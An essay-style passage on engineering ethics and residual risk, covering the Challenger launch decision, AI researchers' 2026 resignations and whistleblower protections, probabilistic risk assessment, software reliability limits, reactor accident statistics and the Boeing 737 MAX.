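Whitbeck uses "responsibility" mainly in a forward-looking sense, for a result that someone has to bring about, such as the safety of the public. People who ask who was responsible for an accident usually mean who was to blame. An engineer can follow a rule against taking bribes just by refusing them, but an engineer responsible for safety has to work out what to do, which takes expert knowledge and some imagination.

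Van de Poel distinguished nine meanings of "responsible", which the structural engineer Jon Schmidt summarises in STRUCTURE magazine's *Risk and Responsibility*. An engineer can have an obligation to protect people from future harm and, after an accident, can be accountable for explaining what happened, blameworthy, or liable for the damage. One of these can apply without the others. For example, a company may have to pay for an accident that was nobody's fault.

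Ross and Athanassoulis (2010), in *The Social Nature of Engineering and Its Implications for Risk Taking*, explain when someone is not to blame for a residual risk. In a case they borrow from the philosopher Bernard Williams, a careful driver of a well-maintained lorry kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will feel terrible, and should, but is not morally responsible for the death. Nearly everyone benefits from driving, shares its risks and accepts them as routine. A man who plays Russian roulette with a stranger's life has no such defence, and is to blame even if the gun does not fire.

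The chlorine plant falls between these cases. Its neighbours bear more of the risk than its customers do, so its engineers can rely on the driver's defence only if they show that the arrangement is fair and have taken as much care as the driver did. An engineer who knows about the cable and says nothing has failed in their responsibility even if the plant never leaks.

Engineers can be responsible only for what they could have foreseen, but accidents keep adding to what they can foresee. Whitbeck describes a heart patient who was connected to two electrical devices plugged into opposite walls. When a janitor plugged a faulty vacuum cleaner into a socket in the next room, current flowed through the ground wire and killed the patient. Hardly anyone could have blamed the devices' designers at the time, but a designer who ignored the danger after that death would have much less excuse.

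### When many people share the work

In a large organisation, it may be hard to find anyone to hold responsible. Suppose the chlorine plant leaks, and investigators ask who let one cable serve both barriers. The designer chose the cable's route before anyone had planned the alarm. The contractor who connected the alarm followed the drawings. The safety analyst saw two circuits on paper and assumed they were separate, and the manager relied on the analyst. Each has a fair excuse, although between them they had all the information needed to prevent the leak.

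Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. Van de Poel and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist, whose work Schmidt summarises, suggest combining three remedies: encouraging people to take responsibility without waiting to be assigned it, agreeing in advance on who will do what, and designing institutions so that ordinary individual decisions do not add up to a disaster. At the plant, the second remedy might mean naming one person to check that the barriers are independent.

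Organisations also make it easy to pass a worry to someone else. Whitbeck draws on the philosopher John Ladd's distinction between official and professional responsibility. An official responsibility belongs to a post, and one person can transfer it completely to another, but a professional responsibility for safety stays with the engineer. After the engineer reports the cable, fixing the problem may be the manager's job, but the engineer still knows about the danger and cannot treat it as someone else's concern.

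### The night before the Challenger launch

On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the Utah company that made the space shuttle's booster rockets, spoke up. Rubber O-rings sealed the joints between each booster's segments to keep hot gas from escaping. Cold rubber is stiff and seals slowly. A year earlier, after a launch with the joints at 53°F (12°C), engineers had found that gas had blown past a primary O-ring. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, wrote to a vice-president in July 1985 that the result of a joint failure could be "a catastrophe of the highest order".

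The joints were forecast to be about 29°F (−2°C) the next morning. On a conference call with NASA, Boisjoly and his colleague Arnold Thompson argued against launching, and Thiokol's vice-president for engineering, Robert Lund, recommended waiting until the joints were at least 53°F. NASA's managers objected. George Hardy said he was "appalled" but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster programme, asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April.

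Thiokol's staff asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Boisjoly and Thompson repeated their objections, but the senior manager present, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers then decided to recommend launching, without asking the engineers to vote. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the recommendation, so a manager in Utah signed it. The NASA officials who gave final approval never heard about the dispute. The shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

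The engineers knew that cold made the seals worse, but they could not say at what temperature a joint would fail. Their charts concentrated on flights with damage, and one of those had taken place at 75°F, so NASA's managers could reply that the evidence was inconclusive. The presidential commission that investigated the accident later compared all the flights. It found damage on all four of the flights at 63°F or below, but only three cases in 20 warmer flights. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage would have been:

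(7/24) × (6/23) × (5/22) × (4/21) ≈ 0.003

That is about 1 in 300. The comparison strongly supports the engineers' advice to wait, though it does not prove that a joint would fail at 29°F.

The engineers should not have needed this calculation to stop the launch. Contractors normally had to show NASA that their equipment was ready to fly, but Boisjoly told the commission that Thiokol's engineers had to prove that night that it was not. NASA's managers reversed the burden of proof by attacking the recommendation to wait, and Thiokol's managers accepted this. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later argued that the managers and engineers had come to treat damaged O-rings as normal over several years because each flight came back safely, and that the managers had not knowingly gambled with the crew's lives. That makes the managers less blameworthy, but it also shows why the people who want to proceed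 should carry the burden of proof.

Troxell, Pinkowitz and Paglioni (2026), in *Beyond the Triplet*, describe a similar shift in ordinary risk analysis. Drawing on the political theorist Langdon Winner, they argue that once people call a danger a "risk", critics have to show that it is unacceptable, and the danger can remain during years of study.

Boisjoly and Thompson had done what Florman thought engineers should do, and they had told their employer and client about their objections, as the codes require. Nobody told the astronauts, who had volunteered for a dangerous job but not for a launch that the booster's own engineers opposed.

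### AI researchers who resigned in 2026

Researchers at AI companies are in a different legal position from licensed engineers. The code of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society, makes the public good the central concern of computing work, but nobody has to join the society to train a model. In 2026 several researchers decided for themselves that the remaining risk was too high.

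Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, on 8 September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reproduces a post in which he said he had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. He accused both companies of racing towards AI that can improve itself and "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes. He believed Anthropic's staff had grasped them but felt they had to win the race because no competitor would act as responsibly.

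Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would have vested, though he still had a stake in OpenAI. He said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead. His complaint was about where the pressure to race would lead, which is harder to check than an accusation of misconduct.

David Robinson spent three and a half years at OpenAI and led the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). In an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October, he wrote that AI companies were not being "nearly careful enough". Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, reports that he argued OpenAI had thrived by trial and error, but that this had become too dangerous as its models grew more capable. Robinson wanted companies to plan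 slowly and build in layers of backup, as nuclear power stations do, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring. It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. In the same week it cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had failed the company's safety tests. The cancellation is evidence that OpenAI's tests could stop a launch, but it does not address Robinson's point about accidents during testing.

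### Should researchers leave or stay?

On 8 October Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, called on employees who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. Bengio (2026), in *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'*, argued that their safety work was not slowing a dangerous race enough, partly because it sometimes conflicted with making the next model easier to ship. He admitted that he once played down the dangers of his own research because he loved the work, and warned that others might be doing the same. He has an interest in the outcome, because he founded LawZero, a non-profit developer of safer AI, and invited people who left to join efforts like it.

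In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026), who left Anthropic, describes how good intentions can weaken. Zarkesh recalls that the company was at first unsure whether to do any research that made AI more capable. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and later came to see pushing ahead as desirable. Zarkesh still believes that Anthropic attracts altruistic people, but if they think the world is safer with Anthropic in front, almost any precaution that slows the company down begins to look harmful to them.

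Engineers who leave a company can keep working on safety elsewhere. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) explains the decision to move to METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems. Benton thinks competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety.

People who stay at AI companies, or join them, can share these fears. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) estimated at least a 10% chance that this kind of technology would destroy humanity's future, and held that no private company should be able to impose such a risk. Carlsmith nevertheless left a large funder of AI safety research to help design the character of Claude. If companies will build these systems anyway, who works on the systems may affect how they behave.

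Bengio himself grants that employees have far more information and resources than outsiders. They can study models and press for delay before release. If all the cautious ones left, less cautious people would take over the tests. Many at the companies also believe that researchers need very capable models to learn how to make later ones safe. Thiokol's McDonald set an encouraging precedent by staying after the *Challenger* accident and leading the redesign of the joint.

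Engineers who stay can also speak out. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of the leading companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow the pace of automated AI development. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly confirmed parts of his account, according to Nolan. Hubinger put the chance that AI would kill everyone within ten years above 10% and said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for controlling superintelligence. Newport (2026), in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, found such replies more shocking than the resignation. Still, the public learned more from them than it would have if Hubinger and Marks had said nothing.

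Neither staying nor leaving is clearly right for every engineer, and the choice depends partly on the job. Coxon's work made models more capable, so staying could reduce the danger only if it was better for Anthropic to be ahead of its competitors. Someone who tests models or reports on their safety can help more directly, if the results can change what the company does. OpenAI's cancelled launch suggests that they sometimes can, while Robinson's and Zarkesh's accounts suggest that competition makes this difficult. An engineer who stays to influence decisions should decide beforehand what would count as failure, because pay and loyalty will make it hard to judge later.

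### Legal protection for those who speak out

British law protects workers who reasonably believe that a disclosure is in the public interest and that someone's health or safety is in danger, even if nobody has broken the law. They can go to their employer, to a regulator such as HSE or, under stricter conditions, to the press. The engineer at the chlorine plant would therefore be fairly safe in telling HSE about the cable. The United States has separate laws for particular industries, including nuclear power and aviation. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would add one for AI.

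California already has a narrower law, in force since January 2026. It forbids developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company with the power to investigate, and large developers must provide an anonymous channel. In the European Union, general whistleblower protection has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026.

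The Californian protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. Robinson might have qualified, but Coxon, who worked on pretraining, probably would not. The protection applies to reports to the authorities, not to social media posts or magazine essays. Even if reported to the authorities, a general warning that competition will lead to disaster is unlikely to count as a specific danger.

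Contracts can discourage people from speaking out even when the law would protect them. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026), which summarises *New York Magazine* interviews with eight former employees of AI companies, reports that some departing staff could keep shares they had already earned only if they promised not to criticise the company. OpenAI dropped such terms in 2024 after they became public. An employee who holds much of the family's wealth in company shares may reasonably doubt that speaking out is worth the risk.

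### What an overruled engineer should do

The three views ask different things of someone who thinks that a remaining risk is too high but has lost the argument:

| View | Engineer at the chlorine plant | Researcher at an AI company |
|---|---|---|
| Serve the employer within the law | Insist that the safety report is accurate, then accept the decision | Object internally, then accept the decision or leave |
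| Hold public safety paramount | Tell HSE if the company will not act | Tell an authority, if one has the power to act |
| Inform the public | Make sure the neighbours know what the estimate assumes | Make the limits of the safety tests public |

At the chlorine plant, the views agree that the engineer must first make sure the safety report mentions the cable. The company is not allowed to give the authorities a misleading report, so even Florman's engineer has to do this. If the company refuses to include the cable, the codes are right that the engineer should go to HSE, and British law protects engineers who do. Whitbeck warns against treating moral problems as a choice between ready-made options, and there may be a solution here that nobody has considered. For example, a battery for the alarm might cost less than a second cable.

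But suppose HSE looks into it and agrees with the manager. The engineer's figure of 1 leak in 100 is also a guess, and the risk to the woman downwind would be below HSE's limit even if the guess were right. The codes require an engineer to notify the right people but don't entitle the engineer to a particular outcome. Florman's view is persuasive here because a competent authority that knows the facts has made the decision. The engineer should still answer honestly if the neighbours ask about the cable.

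An AI researcher usually has no such authority to turn to, because the companies largely decide for themselves which remaining risks to accept. On Florman's view, the researcher should defer to laws that hardly exist, and the codes require notifying an authority that may be unable to act. Broome's duty to inform the public therefore becomes more important, and it applies even if the researcher is wrong about the danger. A researcher can accurately report what the tests covered, what they missed and who disagreed, without giving details that would help an attacker.

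None of the three views generally requires resignation. An engineer who quits over the cable and tells nobody leaves the neighbours with the same risk. A researcher's resignation can do more if the researcher would be hard to replace, or if resigning draws attention to facts that outsiders did not know.

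## Whether very small accident probabilities can be known

The engineer's figure of 1 leak in 100 was a guess, and so was the manager's view that such a leak was too unlikely to matter. Most arguments about residual risk depend on estimates like these. Unless someone can estimate how often a rare accident will happen, an inspector cannot compare a plant with HSE's limits, an economist cannot weigh its costs and benefits, and the woman downwind cannot judge whether her share of the risk is fair.

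Reactor meltdowns are too rare for engineers to measure their frequency by counting them. Engineers instead calculate the probability of a rare accident from the probabilities of more common events, a method called probabilistic risk assessment. Critics doubt that calculated probabilities as low as one in a million or one in a billion mean much.

### Fault trees and event trees

The British engineer F. R. Farmer proposed the general approach of probabilistic risk assessment in 1967, and the Reactor Safety Study of 1975 was the first to apply it to whole nuclear power stations. *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Regulatory Decisionmaking* (Siu, Stutzke and colleagues, 2016), a guide by staff of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reduces the approach to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be.

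Suppose a reactor needs electricity to pump cooling water, even after it shuts down. It takes power from the grid and has two backup diesel generators, either of which can power the pumps on its own.

A fault tree works backwards from a failure to its causes. Each of the reactor's two backup generators is unavailable if it fails to start, which happens 1 time in 100, or if it is under repair, which it is 1% of the time. Either cause is enough, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and gets about 0.02. The reactor loses backup power only if both generators are unavailable, so the analyst multiplies 0.02 by 0.02 and gets 0.0004.

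An event tree works forwards from an initial disturbance. Suppose the grid fails once in 20 years, or 0.05 times a year, and that 9 times in 10 it comes back before the core overheats:

| Does a generator run? | Does the grid return in time? | Result | Frequency per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not needed | Core safe | 0.05 |
| No | Yes | Core safe | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.9 = 0.000018 |
| No | No | Core damage | 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1 = 0.000002 |

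This chain of events damages the core once in 500,000 years. A real assessment covers thousands of chains that start with broken pipes, fires, floods or earthquakes, and adds up their frequencies.

The method's great advantage is that its inputs are much easier to observe than its result. Meltdowns have been rare, but operators have started diesel generators many thousands of times. According to Siu and colleagues, NRC studies of operating records broadly agree with the component failure rates that analysts use. The result can still be wrong if two failures have a common cause, or if the analyst has left out a chain of events.

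### The limits of testing

Engineers can check a calculated failure rate most directly by running the equipment and counting failures. If it fails with probability p in each hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ, or roughly e^(−pn). That chance falls to 5% when pn is about 3. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n per hour.

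A thousand hours without a failure supports a claim of no more than 3 failures per 1,000 hours. Supporting the aviation target of one failure per billion hours would require three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years with one machine and 340 years with a thousand running at once.

Two classic papers from 1993 are about whether any other evidence could close this gap for software, which fails because of design mistakes rather than wear. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) showed that someone who starts with no opinion about a program, and sees it run for 1,000 hours without failing, should give only even odds that it will run for another 1,000 hours without failing. Anyone who concludes from such a test that the program will probably run for a million hours without failing must have believed something nearly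 as strong before the test.

Littlewood and Strigini then considered other grounds for confidence. Engineers can fix each fault as they find it, but they find the common faults first, so each later fix takes longer and achieves less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. A company can point to its record, but if its methods have succeeded on all ten previous projects, and nothing else is known, the chance that they will fail on the next is still 1 in 12. Mathematicians can prove that a program matches its specification, but the specification may describe the real world wrongly. They concluded that combining all this evidence would help only a little. They also rejected the suggestion to build the system without software, because any equally complex design can contain mistakes.

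In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that lengthy testing is still needed even with what looked like the best alternative, in which three teams write separate versions of a program and the computer follows the majority. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. This calculation depends on independence, which Butler and Finelli said nobody can establish without doing the testing it was supposed to replace. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours. Two independent versions would then fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually failed together once in 10 million hours, engineers could test them for a century and probably see no joint failure.

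Experiments gave good reason to doubt that separately written versions of a program fail independently. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers' versions of one program written separately and ran each on a million inputs. The versions failed on the same inputs far more often than independence would predict, probably because some problems are hard for everyone.

Aviation regulators had already accepted that they could not reliably quantify software errors, so they asked manufacturers to follow good programming practice. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, still found this unsatisfactory, because nobody had collected much evidence of how well those practices work. Faster computers let engineers simulate far more hours of operation, but they then had to trust the simulation and the program that checks the answers. Requirements had also become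 stricter. The protection system for Britain's Sizewell B reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in 10 million demands, and the system for a newer design no more than once in a billion.

The limit varies with the software. A nuclear shutdown program may be a few lines long, while air traffic control runs on vast connected systems. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) argues that engineers can measure reliability in at least one useful kind of case, and that a company that only follows a standard in such cases may miss chances to reduce risk. But for complex software that has not yet entered service, a claimed rate of one failure in a billion hours is a goal, with little evidence that the system will meet it.

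### When safeguards fail together

A shared cause, like the power cut that disabled both barriers at the chlorine plant, matters most when engineers have multiplied their way to a very small number. Suppose a tank has three shut-off valves in a row, and each fails 1 time in 1,000. If they fail independently, all three fail together 1 time in a billion:

0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000000001

Suppose that in 1 emergency in 100,000, a fire destroys all three valves. The probability that they all fail is then slightly more than 1 in 100,000, about ten thousand times higher than without the fire risk. Fitting valves ten times as reliable or adding a fourth valve in the same room would make almost no difference, but moving one valve behind a fire wall could help a great deal.

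A single event can disable several safety systems at once, which engineers call a common-cause failure. In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear power station in Alabama was using a candle to look for air leaks around cables when the flame ignited the sealing foam. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled much of the emergency cooling equipment for one reactor. The operators improvised another way to cool it. The Reactor Safety Study, which was then nearly finished, analysed the fire only briefly. Siu and colleagues report that analysts later developed detailed methods for assessing fires.

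*When Failure is an Option* (Downer, 2009) argues that calculations only imperfectly predict how backups work in practice. On 24 June 1982, a British Airways 747 flew into volcanic ash over Indonesia at 37,000 feet, and all four engines stopped. The pilots glided down out of the ash, restarted the engines and landed safely. Multiplying the four engines' small probabilities of failure would have made this seem practically impossible, because that calculation assumes that each engine fails independently of the others.

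At Fukushima, the earthquake cut the power lines and caused a tsunami that flooded most of the backup generators. An event tree like the one above would have included both failures but treated them as independent.

The Reactor Safety Study was one of the first works to show how much common causes of failure matter. Analysts try to allow for them by estimating a general rate from past cases in which several similar components failed at once. This corrects for the usual shared causes, such as a maintenance error repeated on every pump, but not reliably for the unforeseen connections that worried Perrow.

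### When the analysis is mistaken

Even a careful analyst may use a wrong theory or make an arithmetical slip. The philosophers Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. The probability of an accident has two parts:

P(accident) = P(accident if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(accident if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

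In their example, a report puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, so a reader gives it only a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and thinks that even then the catastrophe would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening:

(0.000000001 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 0.000001

A reasonable estimate of the probability is therefore about one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Almost all of that probability comes from the possibility of a mistake.

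The chance that the experts' analysis has a serious flaw is probably higher than 1 in 1,000. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 medical papers if all received as much scrutiny as those in leading journals. Hospital staff get about 1% to 2% of drug doses wrong, even though patients' lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, though most were rounding or copying errors.

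Extra uncertainty could raise or lower an estimate of 40%, but it mostly raises an estimate of one in a billion, which has almost no room to fall. The same correction hardly affects larger estimates. It would add only 1% to the chlorine plant's figure of 1 in 10,000, although a reader who thought a flaw much more likely would add more.

The second number in the correction is itself a guess. If a physicist's proof that an experiment is harmless turns out to contain a mistake, the chance that the experiment would destroy the world could still be far lower than 1 in 1,000. The formula therefore shows that a reader cannot take a tiny figure at face value, but not that the true risk is one in a million. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) applies the point to particle colliders and quotes a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 1 in 10⁴⁰, a number that no human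 argument is reliable enough to support.

A second, independent argument can reduce the problem. If each of two arguments has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million, and the corrected probability in the example falls to about two in a billion. Physicists defended the safety of the collider at CERN partly by calculation and partly by observing that cosmic rays have caused similar collisions in nature for billions of years. But arguments too can fail from a common cause, such as an error in a theory they both assume.

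### Predicted and observed reactor accidents

Reactors have now run long enough for a rough comparison between calculation and experience. Siu and colleagues collected recent estimates for 61 American reactors. They ranged from one core-damage accident in 250,000 years of operation to one in 10,000, with an average of about one in 20,000. The observed rate has been several times higher, but its size depends on what counts as an accident and which reactors belong in the comparison:

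| Accidents counted | Reactors included | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11, including several at early or unusual reactors | Worldwide | 1 in 1,300 reactor-years |
| 6: Fermi 1, Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and three reactors at Fukushima | Worldwide | 1 in 2,600 |
| 3: Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima as a single accident | Worldwide | About 1 in 5,000 |
| 1: Three Mile Island | American water-cooled reactors | 1 in 3,800 |

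Counting Fukushima as one accident is reasonable for a statistical test, because a single tsunami led to all three meltdowns. If reactors worldwide had averaged one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of three or more accidents in the roughly 15,400 reactor-years up to about 2012 would have been only 4%. Including the partial meltdown at Fermi 1, an experimental reactor near Detroit, raises the count to four, and the chance of at least that many is below 1%. The accident rate for the world's reactors as a group has almost certainly been higher than the American estimates.

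Siu and colleagues reply that those estimates do not describe the world's reactors as a group. Dividing accidents by years of operation treats a Soviet reactor of the 1980s and a modern American one as interchangeable. Designs, sites and regulators differ, and operators have made many improvements, some in response to these accidents. The American record alone cannot settle the matter. American reactors have had one accident, but even at a rate of one accident per 20,000 years of operation, they would have had about a 17% chance of at least one by now.

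This defence is fair, but each time the industry excludes an accident because the reactor was different, it has fewer years of relevant experience to support its own figure. *Nuclear accidents and risk assessments*, published by the anti-nuclear group WISE International, reports that the French manufacturer Areva estimated one core-damage accident in 1.6 million years for its EPR design. By the 3/n rule, confirming this would take nearly five million reactor-years without an accident, or 12,000 years for four hundred reactors.

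Another reason to distrust the lowest figures is that Japanese operators estimate far lower accident rates than American operators do for similar reactors. *Why Are Japanese Nuclear Power Plants “So Safe”?* (Narukawa, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) compares estimates for eleven Japanese reactors with those for American reactors of the same generation and broadly similar design, leaving out earthquakes, tsunamis and, where possible, flooding inside the plant. The Japanese estimates averaged about one accident in 400,000 years, and the American ones about one in 42,000.

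Narukawa and colleagues could not explain the tenfold gap by differences between the plants. Japan added emergency equipment after Fukushima, but an earlier assessment found that a separate emergency facility, one of the major additions, cut the estimated frequency only by about half. For some important components, Japanese analysts used failure rates up to ten times lower than American ones. Narukawa and colleagues could not calculate each factor's contribution from the published information, but they concluded that the low figures strongly reflect data and modelling choices. They warned that an operator could use such a figure to justify leaving a plant as it is.

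### Why airliners may be a special case

Airliners seem to show that very small accident probabilities can be known. Their makers, too, claim extraordinary reliability before a new model enters service, and decades of flying have broadly confirmed those claims. In a *Book Review* of Carl Macrae's *Close Calls*, the sociologist John Downer notes that airlines had 51 fatal accidents in 1929, and that the same rate per mile would now mean more than 7,000 a year.

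Downer (2017), in *The Aviation Paradox*, argues that regulators predict the reliability of a new airliner well because it closely resembles earlier ones whose records they know, not because of their calculations. Tests and models always leave something out, and nobody can be sure in advance which omissions matter. For example, engineers test jet engines by firing dead birds into them, but still disagree about how many birds to use, of what kind and at what speed.

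He identifies three habits that make this possible:

- Airlines fly large numbers of nearly identical aircraft for many hours a day, so rare problems eventually appear.
- Investigators go to great lengths to explain each accident, and manufacturers change their designs accordingly. Two De Havilland Comets broke up in the 1950s because stress had cracked the metal at the corners of their squarish windows, which pressure tests had failed to reveal. Airliner windows have been rounded ever since.
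- Manufacturers change the basic design slowly, so old lessons still apply. They waited for decades of military experience before they relied on electronic flight controls and new composite materials.

Concorde was the exception. Its speed required new wings, new alloys and an unusual landing gear, and it made only about 50,000 flights before it retired in 2003. One of them ended in a crash that killed everyone on board. Downer concludes that Concorde was at least ten times less reliable than ordinary jets. One accident is weak evidence, but at a rate of one fatal crash per million flights, Concorde would have had only about a 5% chance of any fatal crash in 50,000 flights.

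Reactors lack most of these advantages. The world had about 400 in 2011, spread across several types and generations, and builders adapt even reactors of the same type to their sites. After Chernobyl and Fukushima, nuclear experts said that the accidents had little bearing on other designs. Downer answers that if accidents in other designs are irrelevant, so are those designs' years without accidents. Nuclear regulators therefore have to rely on tests and models, whereas aviation regulators only appear to. Downer's 2024 book *Rational Accidents* extends the argument to other technologies that can fail catastrophically, such as deep-sea drilling platforms.

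Downer is right about the source of aviation's success, but flight experience has not confirmed every figure, even for airliners. With a fleet that flies nine million hours a year, testing a claim of one serious system failure in 10 million hours takes a little over three years. Experience supports that overall figure, but the limit of one in a billion hours for a single type of failure still rests on analysis, because testing it with the same fleet would take more than 300 years.

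He also gives too little weight to evidence from reactor parts. Reactors differ, but many of their pumps, valves and generators are similar. The NRC's goal of less than one core-damage accident in 10,000 reactor-years is also far easier to check than Areva's figure. Supporting the NRC's goal would take 30,000 reactor-years without an accident, roughly twice the experience the world had in 2012. Analysis would have to extrapolate much less from that experience than it does for a probability of one in a million.

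### The assumptions behind the Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX, which entered service in 2017, shows how a new hazard can enter a familiar design. Boeing fitted larger engines to an airliner that dated from the 1960s. The new engines changed how the plane handled when its nose was high, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. In October 2018, a faulty sensor reading set off MCAS repeatedly on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta. The same thing happened in March 2019 on an Ethiopian Airlines flight from Addis Ababa. The two crashes killed 346 people.

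MCAS acted on a reading from only one sensor at a time. This was acceptable under Boeing's analysis because Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major" rather than "catastrophic". The limit for a major failure is one in 100,000 flight hours, ten thousand times the limit for a catastrophic one. In classing it this way, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and counter it within seconds.

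The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing had tested its assumption about how 737 MAX pilots would respond to MCAS, the plane's automatic nose-down software, in simulators without the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The pilots who died had to deal with several warnings at once while MCAS kept pushing the nose down again after they corrected it. The Lion Air pilots had never been told that the software existed. An accurate failure rate for the sensor would not have corrected Boeing's analysis, because the mistake was about how pilots would respond after the sensor failed.

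Learning from accidents was also too slow. After the first crash, the Federal Aviation Administration estimated that the fleet might have about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the software. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

The case supports Downer's view that aviation is safest when designs change little. But someone has to judge whether a change is small, and Boeing had a commercial reason to call this one small, because airlines wanted to avoid the cost of retraining pilots in simulators.

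A sound design also has to be built properly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of another 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it. Downer notes in *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety* that people would probably have died if anyone had been sitting beside the panel.

### Learning from small failures

The researchers who thought Perrow too pessimistic about organisations study what they call high-reliability organisations. They offer the sceptics a different reply, that safety depends less on a correct forecast than on how people respond to unexpected events. Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts, Gene Rochlin and others at the University of California, Berkeley, began this work in the 1980s.

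On an aircraft carrier's flight deck, even the most junior sailor who sees a danger may stop a landing, and officers do not punish a sailor who turns out to be wrong. Crews also walk the deck looking for loose objects that an engine could suck in. These practices do not require knowing the probability of a crash, and they can protect against dangers that no fault tree includes.

Engineers can also use small failures to correct an estimate long before a disaster. In the earlier calculation for the chlorine plant, the automatic valve should fail to stop a serious leak once in 1,000 years, and the operator should then stop the gas 9 times out of 10. A hundred such plants should have one such valve failure every ten years, but only one large release in a century. If they report a valve failure every year, their engineers know that the estimate is about ten times too low, probably before anyone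 has died. The NRC has a programme of this kind, which examines incidents at American reactors and calculates how close each came to damaging the core.

This research has limits as evidence. The Berkeley group chose organisations that already had good records, so it could not show how often organisations with the same habits have disasters anyway. Carrier crews also land aircraft many times a day and get far more practice at handling trouble than reactor operators do. Good habits are a reason to think a plant is safer than a badly run one with the same equipment, but a regulator cannot use them to determine whether the plant's risk is one in 10,000 or one in a million.

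### Using a number that may be wrong

Defenders of probabilistic assessment say that critics misunderstand its purpose. Siu and colleagues deny that the method predicts the future, and note that the NRC also relies on conventional engineering analysis, safety margins and inspections. An assessment can be useful even if its overall risk estimate is wrong. Before 1975, regulators concentrated on the sudden break of a large cooling pipe, but the Reactor Safety Study found that smaller breaks and human errors could matter more. Later studies drew attention to the loss of all electrical power, and a French study showed that a reactor could be about as dangerous when shut down as when running at full power.

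Littlewood and Strigini did much to show the limits of such numbers, but they still defend using them. Some engineers would stop assigning probabilities to design mistakes and rely on better working practices instead. But they would still need to decide which practices are good enough, and that depends on how often the resulting systems will fail. Stating the probability, and how confident anyone can be in it, at least lets readers see when the evidence is weak.

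A comparison between two designs is usually more reliable than the estimated accident probability of either one, because many errors affect both estimates alike. An analyst who underestimates how often the grid fails will still correctly conclude that a third backup generator reduces risk more in a separate, flood-proof building than beside the first two. However, a comparison can mislead if the analysis omits a hazard that affects only one design.

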